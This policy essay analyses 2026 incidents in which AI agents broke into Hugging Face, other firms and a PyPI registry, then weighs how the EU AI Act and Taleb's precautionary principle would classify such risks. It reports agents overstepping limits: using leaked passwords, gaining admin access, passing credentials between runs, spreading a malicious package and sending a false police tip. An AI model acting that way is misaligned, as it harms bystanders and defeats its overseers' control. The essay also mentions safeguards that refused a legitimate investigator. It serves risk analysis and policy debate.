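### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its live infrastructure. The company did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

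OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their safeguards reduced. The models went outside the test to find its solutions and took them from Hugging Face's production database. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

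The agents also got into four accounts on four other services, using passwords already exposed on the internet. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. The attack therefore travelled from OpenAI's network through a bystander's account to Hugging Face, and no person directed any of these steps. But none of the compromised systems became the source of attacks on a growing number of others.

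An incident inside OpenAI was closer to multiplication, because abilities gained in one test run passed to others without further human action. Agents in separate runs began leaving notes for one another, including working passwords, and agents in other runs used what they found. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. This happened on OpenAI's own computers, where staff could shut it down, and they disabled 311 of the folders the agents had used for messages.

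Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop it. On 27 June its on-call staff looked into related activity and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July the company took a compromised internal service offline, but it resumed its hacking tests two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect its models with the intrusion until 20 July. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

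The defences that worked were thus the victim's own, and Hugging Face was unusually well prepared. It detected the attack partly with AI and used AI again to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for help with the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to run GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. A small hospital under a similar attack might have neither the staff nor the hardware to do this.

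Hugging Face repaired most of the damage by rebuilding the compromised machines, closing the flaws and replacing the stolen passwords. But it could not make its private code secret again. One agent also copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, where anyone could have saved them. These losses are permanent but limited, so they are local harm in Taleb's sense.

Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so if the agents had tampered with a popular one, the harm could have reached everyone who installed it. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and found nothing wrong when it checked its published software. The agents were looking for the answers to a test and had little reason to alter anyone's model. Their narrow goal may have limited the harm as much as any defence did, and a criminal using the same abilities might have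 a different goal.

### Anthropic's models on other people's systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic wrote only that it had briefed the White House.

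In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Police found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

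The harm did not spread, and nobody had to repair anything. But Anthropic took 72 days to discover the submission and another nine to tell the police. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone at Anthropic knew it was false. Anthropic has since switched off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

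Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the intrusions it had already disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online.

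In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to attack a fictional company and published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. In the hour or so it was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One was a scanner belonging to a security company that the model had never targeted. The package sent back the company's passwords, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic defences then removed the package.

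Of these incidents, this one came closest to propagating harm, because it reached people who had no connection with the test or its intended target. Unlike a worm, the package did not spread from those 15 systems to others. If each had passed it to 15 more, and each of those to another 15, the last step alone would have reached 3,375 systems. Without such copying, harm grows roughly in proportion to the time the package stays online. At 15 systems an hour, it would have reached about 720 in two days.

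In one of the other two incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs the model recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In the other incident, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. It is good when a model stops by itself, but only PyPI's defences would also have worked against an attacker who wanted to continue.

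These accounts depend heavily on the companies' own searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found more cases in its tests. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

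The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). But someone running a downloaded model at home may keep no logs, so the record is probably least complete for the people with the worst intentions.

### Experiments on hacking, biology and persuasion

In these incidents, the agents were pursuing other goals. Controlled tests can show how far a model would get against a harder target. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network. They succeeded without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research.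 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion, never succeeded on this network.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. No real harm could spread, and the institute could reset the network afterwards. The test covered one company, so it does not show whether a model could use one victim to reach the next. The results still show that skill and cost are becoming weaker barriers to attackers. At the median cost, attempts on a thousand networks would cost $168,000, although defenders would stop some of those attempts.

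After the July intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. Running the model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. People who run a downloaded model privately can leave these safeguards out. If downloadable models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Epoch AI estimated, one with abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's could appear around the middle of 2027.

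In biology, practical skill has been a stronger barrier, at least for beginners. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks (Hong et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If the two groups were equal in size, and 5% succeeded without a model and 10% with one, the researchers would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting the improvement. The models are also well over a year old, and trained biologists might benefit from them in ways novices cannot.

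The trial also concerned only the work that comes before an outbreak. The difficulty of laboratory work reduces the number of people who could make a dangerous virus, but it does not slow a contagious virus after its release. If even one such virus is released, vaccines, quarantine and other defences have to contain it.

The effect of AI persuasion depends heavily on the method. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. This is evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly reshape people's politics during everyday use, although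 it covers only one issue.

Neither figure measures whether the participants went on to persuade their friends. A popular chatbot could have a wide influence even if they didn't, because it can talk to millions of people directly. In an electorate of 50 million, one percentage point is 500,000 people, which could decide a close vote. This influence would resemble the fires with a single cause, which don't have to spread from town to town. Most of the harm would be recoverable, as with other election manipulation.

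### What past survival can prove

Taleb and colleagues argue that people cannot dismiss a risk of ruin just because ruin has not happened yet. They are logically right, since anything that ends in ruin has a record free of ruin until then. In their account of the Earth's history, for example, major extinctions have come millions of years apart, so ten thousand years of records would probably contain none.

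A record without ruin still limits how large the risk can have been. Under the earlier formula for repeated, independent exposures, setting the chance of surviving n of them at 5% gives a rough upper limit for the risk p of each:

p ≈ 3 / n

After a thousand safe exposures, the upper limit on the risk of ruin is about 0.3% per exposure. At that level of risk, the chance of ruin during the next thousand exposures is 95%. A safe record alone therefore cannot rule out a high chance of ruin over another period of the same length.

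Survival helps to distinguish large risks from small ones. Suppose an analyst thinks a technology is equally likely to have a 10% or a 0.01% chance of causing ruin each year. The chance of surviving ten years is 35% in the first case and 99.9% in the second, so after ten safe years the analyst should put the probability of the smaller risk at about 74%. If the two possibilities were instead 0.1% and 0.01%, ten safe years would barely change their probabilities. And if ruin would leave no observers, even the 74% figure is too optimistic, because anyone making the calculation must have survived.

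Taleb and colleagues cite the Earth's long survival to dismiss the risk from natural variations. This is consistent with their warning only if past survival is stronger evidence of safety when the record is long and the future resembles the past. AI agents have a record of only a few years, and they keep changing. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the institute's network did not show what its successors would do there.

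Critics object that if no observation can weaken a warning, people could issue it about any new technology, and a regulator could not tell when to relax. This objection succeeds against anyone who treats all evidence of safety as irrelevant. Taleb, however, accepts evidence that an exposure's effects are not systemic. Observations of how harm spreads and what blocks it can therefore weaken the warning, even when survival alone cannot. For these observations to guide a regulator, both sides need to agree beforehand which ones would count.

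### Observations that would count each way

| What to observe | Evidence that harm can propagate | Evidence that harm stays local |
|---|---|---|
| Passage between organisations | Each victim's systems attack others without further human action | Harm ends with the first victims |
| New victims per victim | More than one, for several rounds | Fewer than one, in repeated cases |
| Barriers | One flaw defeats several at once | Different barriers repeatedly stop serious attempts |
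| Speed | Harm multiplies before defenders notice | Defenders notice and act first |
| Size of incidents | One incident outweighs all earlier ones combined | The largest remain a small share of the total |
| Recovery | Nobody can find or remove every copy | Services and data return to normal |

By these standards, the 2026 incidents give moderate support to the view that harm from AI agents stays local. The attacks ended after one or two steps, and the victims kept operating. But slow detection counts against that view. OpenAI took days to trace its own agents, and Anthropic took months to find some of its cases. The delays did little damage because the harm was not multiplying, but they could be disastrous with a worm, which spreads by copying itself.

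A barrier that repeatedly stops attacks is stronger evidence of safety than survival alone, but it takes many trials to show that a barrier is reliable. If a filter stops 20 attacks out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same 5% standard as before. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three will fail in only one attack in a thousand. But if a single flaw opens all three, they are no better than one. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from July and now recommends overlapping protections that do not depend on one another.

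Researchers could test for propagation without waiting for a real disaster. The UK AI Security Institute could connect several simulated companies, give each its own defenders, and start a model inside one of them. The average number of other companies that each compromised company infects would be a direct estimate of the reproduction number. If it stayed well below one across many models and network designs, that would be evidence that harm stays local. An average above one would be a reason for much stricter precautions, even if no such attack had happened outside a laboratory.

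Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with an engineered virus. Regulators would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether models help trained biologists as well as novices, whether suppliers refuse suspicious orders, and how quickly health authorities contain natural outbreaks. Taleb's argument is strongest for this danger, because nobody could directly observe how the virus spreads until an outbreak had begun.

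## Can a general-purpose technology be classified as a whole?

A language model that could help someone make a contagious virus can also help millions of people with homework, contracts and computer code. Whether these uses belong in one class depends mainly on how feasible it is to prevent the ruinous one while allowing the rest. Taleb and colleagues' judgments of several older technologies show when it makes sense to judge a technology as a whole.

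### Nuclear energy, crops and medicines

Taleb and colleagues call for precaution with nuclear energy only when it is used in large quantities. Researchers have studied meltdowns, radiation leaks and waste extensively, but widespread use might still carry a risk that nobody has noticed. Taleb and colleagues give no figure for what counts as a small quantity, so analysts would have to work that out and make sure the threats stayed local. Waste makes this harder, because some of it remains dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years.

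Taleb and colleagues make no such allowance for small quantities of genetically modified crops. Unlike reactors, plants reproduce through seeds and pollen, so even one field could start a much wider spread. They also object to monoculture, which means planting a single crop over large areas. In 2014, almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified. Corn is an ingredient in so many processed foods that a mistake about its health effects would affect nearly everyone. Taleb and colleagues consider traditional breeding safer because it changes plants slowly, and a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it can spread.

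Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccines because they see no systemic risk in them, and antibiotics as long as the scale of use stays local. The condition on antibiotics makes sense because bacteria that survive a drug can carry their resistance to other countries. The exemption for vaccines is less obviously justified. Health services give the same vaccine to very large numbers of people, which creates a shared exposure much like monoculture. The oral polio vaccine also contains a weakened live virus that can pass between people and, in rare cases, regain the ability to paralyse. Taleb and colleagues could answer that most vaccines can harm only the people who receive them, and that doctors can stop giving a faulty one.

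These verdicts apply to a technology at a particular scale and in a particular setting. The theory justifies condemning a whole technology only when even a small amount of it could spread without limit. By that standard, "AI" is too broad a class to judge as a whole, since it includes both a chess program on a laptop and an agent that can copy itself to other computers.

### How a plant is made, or what it does

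Critics think "genetically modified" is too broad a category as well. The Daily Maverick opinion column *Why Nassim Taleb's anti-GMO position is nonsense* argues that few crops can spread uncontrollably, because breeders select plants for large-scale farming, not survival in the wild. It also points out that monoculture is much older than genetic engineering, and that the potato blight Taleb uses as an example struck in the nineteenth century. Genetic engineers usually change one or a few known genes, whereas conventional breeding changes many at random.

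The point about monoculture is strong. If the danger is that one disease could destroy a staple crop, a regulator should limit how much land farmers plant with one variety, however breeders produced it. The number of altered genes matters less, because one unfamiliar gene could do more harm than a hundred familiar ones. Whether a crop can spread depends on the species, which favours judging crops one by one. Maize hardly survives without farmers, but oilseed rape grows wild along roadsides and can cross with related weeds.

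*Product, not process!* makes the general case for judging each product rather than the method used to make it. It compares regulators to Procrustes, the robber in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their feet to fit a bed, and argues that the only rational question is whether a particular plant is safe. *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics* gives the example of herbicide-tolerant crops. Breeders can produce very similar plants with or without genetic engineering, yet almost everywhere only the engineered ones are heavily regulated. Judging the product need not mean weaker rules, since a regulator could impose strict tests on both. Canada already works roughly this way. Its regulators assess plants with new traits regardless of the method that produced them, as *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* explains.

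However, a regulator knows how a breeder made a plant before anyone knows everything the plant will do, so the method can be a reasonable signal that the plant needs a closer look. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries* calls the distinction between product and process questionable, because a proper risk analysis considers both. The choice between them mainly affects which plants regulators examine at all.

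The AI Act's compute threshold is also a process-based trigger. The debate over crops suggests that even a crude trigger of this kind can be useful, provided that the model itself is then assessed.

Taleb and colleagues partly agree with their critics about the label "GMOs." They explain on their project page that they use it to mean transgenics, organisms that carry genes transferred from other species. They call the broader term deceitful because it groups transgenics with other kinds of genetic change. They still judge transgenic crops as a group, but that group is smaller than their paper's title suggests.

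### How the EU divided its class of modified organisms

The EU's 2001 directive covers organisms with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally. The legal scholar Krämer, quoted in *Regulatory hurdles for genome editing*, reads this as a process-based definition, which depends on the method used rather than the resulting organism. Companies need authorisation before they release or sell such an organism, and must label and monitor it.

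Gene editing made this class harder to defend. Mutagenesis changes an organism's DNA without adding foreign genes. Older techniques use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and breeders keep the useful plants. Newer techniques can make a change at a chosen point. A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and eight other associations challenged a French rule that exempted all mutagenesis from the law on genetically modified organisms.

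The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, decided the case on 25 July 2018. According to its press release on the judgment, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), plants produced by mutagenesis are genetically modified organisms, but the directive exempts those made with older techniques that have a long safety record. The court reasoned that the new techniques could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and could produce new varieties at a far higher rate, so exempting them would fail to respect the precautionary principle.

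Many scientists were dismayed. EU Law Analysis (2018), a legal blog, quotes the plant scientist Stefan Jansson, who had photographed the same cabbage before and after the ruling, as saying, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." But the court's concern about the rate of production was reasonable, because a technique that is harmless in one cabbage may be riskier when companies use it to release thousands of new varieties.

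In 2021, the European Commission concluded that the law was unsuitable for some gene-edited plants. One reason was that laboratories cannot always distinguish an edited plant from one that acquired the same mutation by chance, so inspectors could not reliably enforce the rules. The Commission proposed a reform in 2023, and the Parliament and Council adopted it on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the Commission. Until then, the old rules continue to cover edited plants.

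The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories of edited plants and leaves transgenic ones where they were:

| Plant | Treatment under the reform |
|---|---|
| Category 1: edited plants that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding | Exempt from the law on modified organisms once an authority confirms the category |
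| Category 2: all other edited plants | Authorisation, labelling and tracing, with some adapted procedures |
| Transgenic plants | The existing law on modified organisms |

A plant qualifies for category 1 only if the size and number of its genetic changes stay within set limits. Plants that breeders have edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify, however small the change. Herbicide tolerance can lead to more spraying and to resistant weeds, and the legislators acknowledge that this can happen whichever breeding technique produced the crop.

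The reform only partly makes the shift that Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* describes, from how breeders made a plant to what it looks like genetically. The legislators still treat transgenic plants as a separate group because of how they are made, and the exclusions from category 1 depend on what a plant does on a farm. They also left out edited animals and microorganisms because scientists know less about them.

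The reform doesn't refute Taleb, since transgenic plants remain under the strictest rules. It shows that legislators can start with a broad class when they know little about a technology, then divide the class as evidence accumulates. But the EU took 25 years to divide this one, including almost eight after the ruling. A broad class for AI models would need a much faster way to exempt the harmless ones.

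### The argument from the worst use

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) calls general-purpose AI a "dual-use technology" that governments will need to regulate as such. The term usually refers to technology with both civilian and military uses, but here it covers anything that can benefit or harm society. On that definition, kitchen knives are dual-use too, so the label alone doesn't justify putting AI in a high class. A fuller argument has these steps:

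1. The technology has at least one use that could lead to ruin.
2. Nobody can provide its harmless uses without also providing that one.
3. Permitting the technology therefore means permitting the ruinous use.
4. Regulators should therefore classify the whole technology by its worst use.

The first step requires a believable route to ruin. Grist's *Dealing with the rational fear about GMOs and global catastrophe* finds Taleb's rule too sweeping, but still accepts precaution for an AI that evolves, copies itself and takes over the world, because people can at least imagine how that might happen. That is a low standard. An engineered pandemic meets a higher one, because we already know from natural viruses that the harm can spread.

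The second step is about whether two uses are separable, meaning that someone can allow one and reliably prevent the other. Morphine's uses are partly separable, since doctors can prescribe it to patients while the law keeps it off supermarket shelves. If Taleb and colleagues are right about pollen, genetically modified crops fail this test, because a farmer who plants them for food cannot stop them from breeding with wild relatives.

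Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, reject classifying a model as a whole for a different reason. Programs that score loan applicants, tenants and job candidates raise similar concerns about fairness, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model raises different concerns depending on its use, such as unsuitable content and copyright when it writes children's stories, invented facts and breaches of confidentiality when it drafts legal documents, and security flaws when it writes software. A rule for the whole model has to leave out the details that make each use risky, so Wang and colleagues expect model-level rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

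This argument is persuasive for harms that arise in a particular use. It is less persuasive when a model can help with a contagious weapon, because every copy of the model has that ability, including the copy inside a children's story app. A regulator could classify the model as a whole for this one danger and leave the others to the Act's tiers for particular uses. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) similarly recommends that governments define general-purpose models for national security purposes, but focus on specific tasks for other aims until there is more evidence.

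### What keeps uses apart, and what removes the separation

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of withdrawal. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

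These controls are weak at separating many everyday crimes, whose harm is local, from legitimate uses, but they can work better for some of the most dangerous requests. A phishing email, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, may look exactly like marketing, while a request for a dangerous virus looks different from a request for help with school biology.

Once a developer publishes the parameters, it loses nearly all of these controls. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies. Users can switch off a filter that runs alongside the model. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests, and people have already made thousands of text models this way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer can no longer detect patterns of abuse or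 trace a particular misuse to its source. Someone who steals a closed model's parameters is equally free of the developer's controls.

Open models, which people can download, are not necessarily much weaker than closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models can also weaken the controls on closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open model to find flaws in similar closed models.

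Keeping every model closed would also have drawbacks. Open models let independent researchers study systems that only a few companies can afford to build. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that keeping some models closed might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

Developers can try to build the separation into the model before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and that removing whole scientific fields seems to make the protection more durable. In one case the filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. It is still unclear how well the method could work for hacking,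 because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a different method, which steers unwanted knowledge into a particular set of parameters during training so that the developer can then delete them. The researchers used it to remove one language from a bilingual model, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some training texts were mislabeled, the trade-off between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest was better than with filtering. But removing biology also leaves the model unable to help medical students, and separating a whole subject from everything else is easier than separating weapons research from vaccine research.

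Even this coarse separation could be useful. A developer could publish a version without advanced biology and offer the full version only to laboratories it had vetted. The two versions would share most of their training but could belong in different classes.

### What a 99% filter achieves

Separation is usually a matter of degree, and the amount a regulator should demand depends on the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and that people make 1,000 independent attempts to get past it. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

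1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

On average, ten of the 1,000 attempts get past the filter. If each success lets a fraudster steal €1,000, the filter works very well, reducing the expected loss from €1 million to €10,000. If a single success means ruin, the filter is almost useless, because ruin is nearly certain with or without it. Keeping the chance of any success to 1% would require a filter that misses only about one attempt in 100,000.

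The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The table compares it with two other invented cases, each with 1,000 planned attempts:

| Case | Chance of at least one success | Average successes |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses each attempt independently, 1% of the time | 99.996% | 10 |
| The filter has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets everything through, and otherwise stops everything | 1% | 10 |
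| Ten people plan 100 attempts each, but the developer bans anyone whose attempt it blocks | 9.6% | 0.1 |

In the single-flaw case, the average is the same but the chance of ruin is a hundred times lower. This case is worse for fraud in one respect, since all 1,000 attempts might succeed together. Real filters probably fall between the two cases, because attackers share methods that work and keep trying when one fails.

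Banning people helps a great deal because it prevents their later attempts. It works only if the developer can recognise people who return with new accounts, and it is impossible once someone has downloaded the model.

A request that gets past the filter may still not cause a disaster. If one in a million successful requests led to ruin, the ten successes would carry a total risk of about one in 100,000. With a million attempts instead of 1,000, about 10,000 would succeed and the risk would rise to about 1%. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the filter fails, how many people are trying, and what obstacles they face after the model has answered.

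### The comparison with electricity

Electricity and computing also have terrible uses, but nobody puts them in the highest risk class for that reason. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a similar argument. In a written statement to the US Senate, Ng distinguished a technology, such as the electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender or an electric car. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter opposing a Californian AI safety bill, Ng adds a guided bomb to the list. Ng argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. Ng would have regulators examine each application and ban some, including certain munitions.

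Ng's reply is stronger than a claim that AI is harmless. He concedes that nobody knows how to build a model that people cannot adapt to harmful uses, and so largely accepts the second step of the worst-use argument. But he argues that society tolerates bad uses that cannot be separated from good ones when the good ones are far more valuable. For local harm, this is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and Taleb and colleagues would not object to it.

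Marcus answers in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* that explosives are also dual-use, but governments don't let people make and sell them freely. Explosives cause local harm, so governments already control the supply of a technology that doesn't threaten ruin. But mines and demolition companies can still buy explosives, because licences separate them from most of the dangerous buyers.

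Electricity is regulated both by use and as a whole system. Safety rules for a kettle differ from those for a dialysis machine, but engineers also have to protect the entire grid, since a fault in one place can black out a region. Computing is a closer comparison with AI because software can copy itself. Governments have restricted exports of the most powerful computers, partly because these computers can help design weapons, while leaving ordinary ones alone.

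The comparison with electricity holds when the worst likely harm is local, or when the technology supplies only a part that attackers could easily get elsewhere. A bomb-maker can buy a motor anywhere, so the authorities do better to control the explosive. Each bomb also needs its own motor and explosive, so the harm does not multiply by itself. The comparison fails if a model supplies the scarce expertise for making a contagious virus, because a single success could start an outbreak that spreads without further use of the model.

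Ng's reasoning is sound for a model that runs only on its developer's computers and is useful to criminals mainly for phishing. It would be much harder to defend for a downloadable model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. People also know what effects electricity has had, but they have to classify new models before they have a comparable record.

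## What the classification requires: managed risk or refusal

The Act lets a company sell a systemic-risk model while it manages the risk, whereas ruin-based precaution would keep a model that might cause ruin off the market until its developer had proved it safe. The two rules differ most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for a new model.

### The duties in Article 55

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the Act's text, lists four duties for providers of systemic-risk models, in addition to those of every general-purpose provider:

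- **Evaluation:** they must test the model with standardised, up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation:** they must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, whether these come from the model's development, sale or use.
- **Incident reporting:** they must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
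- **Cybersecurity:** they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

The article does not limit the risk that remains after mitigation or require a company to get permission before a sale. A company that cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to 5% has mitigated the risk, and so has one that cuts it to one in a billion. The Code of Practice sets out how to decide how much mitigation is enough.

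Providers can use the Code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A provider that follows neither has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and that signatories gain legal certainty and face less administrative work. But Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition, includes the warning that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

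### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

A company following the Code's safety chapter (in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute) first writes a framework for managing risk. For each of the four specified risks, such as cyber offence, it defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company describes the protections it would need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

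For biological risk, a company might define a middle tier for models that help a novice fix failed laboratory steps, and a top tier for models that guide a novice through most of the procedure. It might require filters and protection against theft at the middle tier, and restrict top-tier models to vetted laboratories. Suppose the top tier begins when novices complete 50% of the steps with the model's help. If they complete 30% in a test, the model appears to belong in the middle tier.

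The Code also requires a safety margin, because the test may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may improve later, and people may get around the safeguards. If the company allowed for an error of 25 percentage points, it would have to treat this model as top-tier.

The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, whether it is developing the model, using it internally or selling it. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment. The Code therefore provides for refusal, but the company makes the decision.

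Before the sale, the company sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, what would invalidate that conclusion and how it decided to proceed. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the tiers make companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around launch. This is an advantage because by then a company has paid for the training and may have customers waiting.

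However, a company can change its framework, as long as it records what it changed and why. Reaching a higher tier may also require it only to add protections, not to stop. The commitment works mainly by letting the AI Office see when a company weakens it, since the company must give the office the unredacted framework and any update within five business days.

### Who sets the acceptable level

The company first sets the level of risk it will accept. Neither Article 55 nor the Code's rules on acceptance set a numerical limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. The company must say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision, but it doesn't have to give them any influence.

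The Code does require some internal checks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If different people hold them, the manager who wants to launch a model is not the only one judging whether it is safe.

Independent evaluators can also check the company's work. After release, signatories normally have to give them free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and usually cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators can show that a company underestimated its model, but they cannot stop the company from selling it.

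The Commission can reject the company's judgement, but the company does not have to wait for its approval. If the AI Office has not finished reading the report by the launch date, the model can go on sale anyway.

### What a developer would have to prove under Taleb's rule

Under Taleb and colleagues' rule, the developer would carry the burden of proof, and no benefit could outweigh a risk of ruin. But a refusal need not be permanent, because the developer could change the plan to remove the possibility of ruin.

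Testing alone could hardly meet this burden. By the earlier rule of thumb for safe records, a developer would need about three million independent trials without a disaster to show that the risk in each was below one in a million. Taleb and colleagues also doubt that controlled experiments can reveal every effect of an action on a complex system. A developer would do better to show that harm could not spread, for example because the model runs only on isolated computers and contains no information about viruses or hacking. Probably no developer could show this today for a highly capable model with internet access and millions of users, so in practice the rule would amount to refusal for such a model.

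Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that keep harm from spreading, which for AI could mean testing agents on machines with no internet connection or offering a model only to vetted users. The Code's examples of safety measures include this kind of staged access and initially withholding the model's parameters. Taleb and colleagues' other remedy is to remove the source of the threat, which could mean not training the model or removing its dangerous ability.

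They would presumably oppose defensive AI agents that hunt for hostile ones, since these would add something new to the system. This opposition seems too strong when the possible harm is local, as Hugging Face detected the July intrusion partly with AI. It is more reasonable if the defensive agents would need wide access to the world's computers, because a fault in them could then spread just as widely.

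| | The Act and the Code | Ruin-based precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The company justifies its decision, and the Commission needs grounds to overrule it | The developer must prove safety |
| Standard | Acceptable risk, with a safety margin | Near-certainty |
| Can benefits justify the risk? | The Code's rules on acceptance don't address this | Not if the risk is ruin |
| Response to poor evidence | A larger safety margin | No release |
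| Outcome if no regulator acts | The company may release the model | The developer holds the model back |

### Restriction and recall
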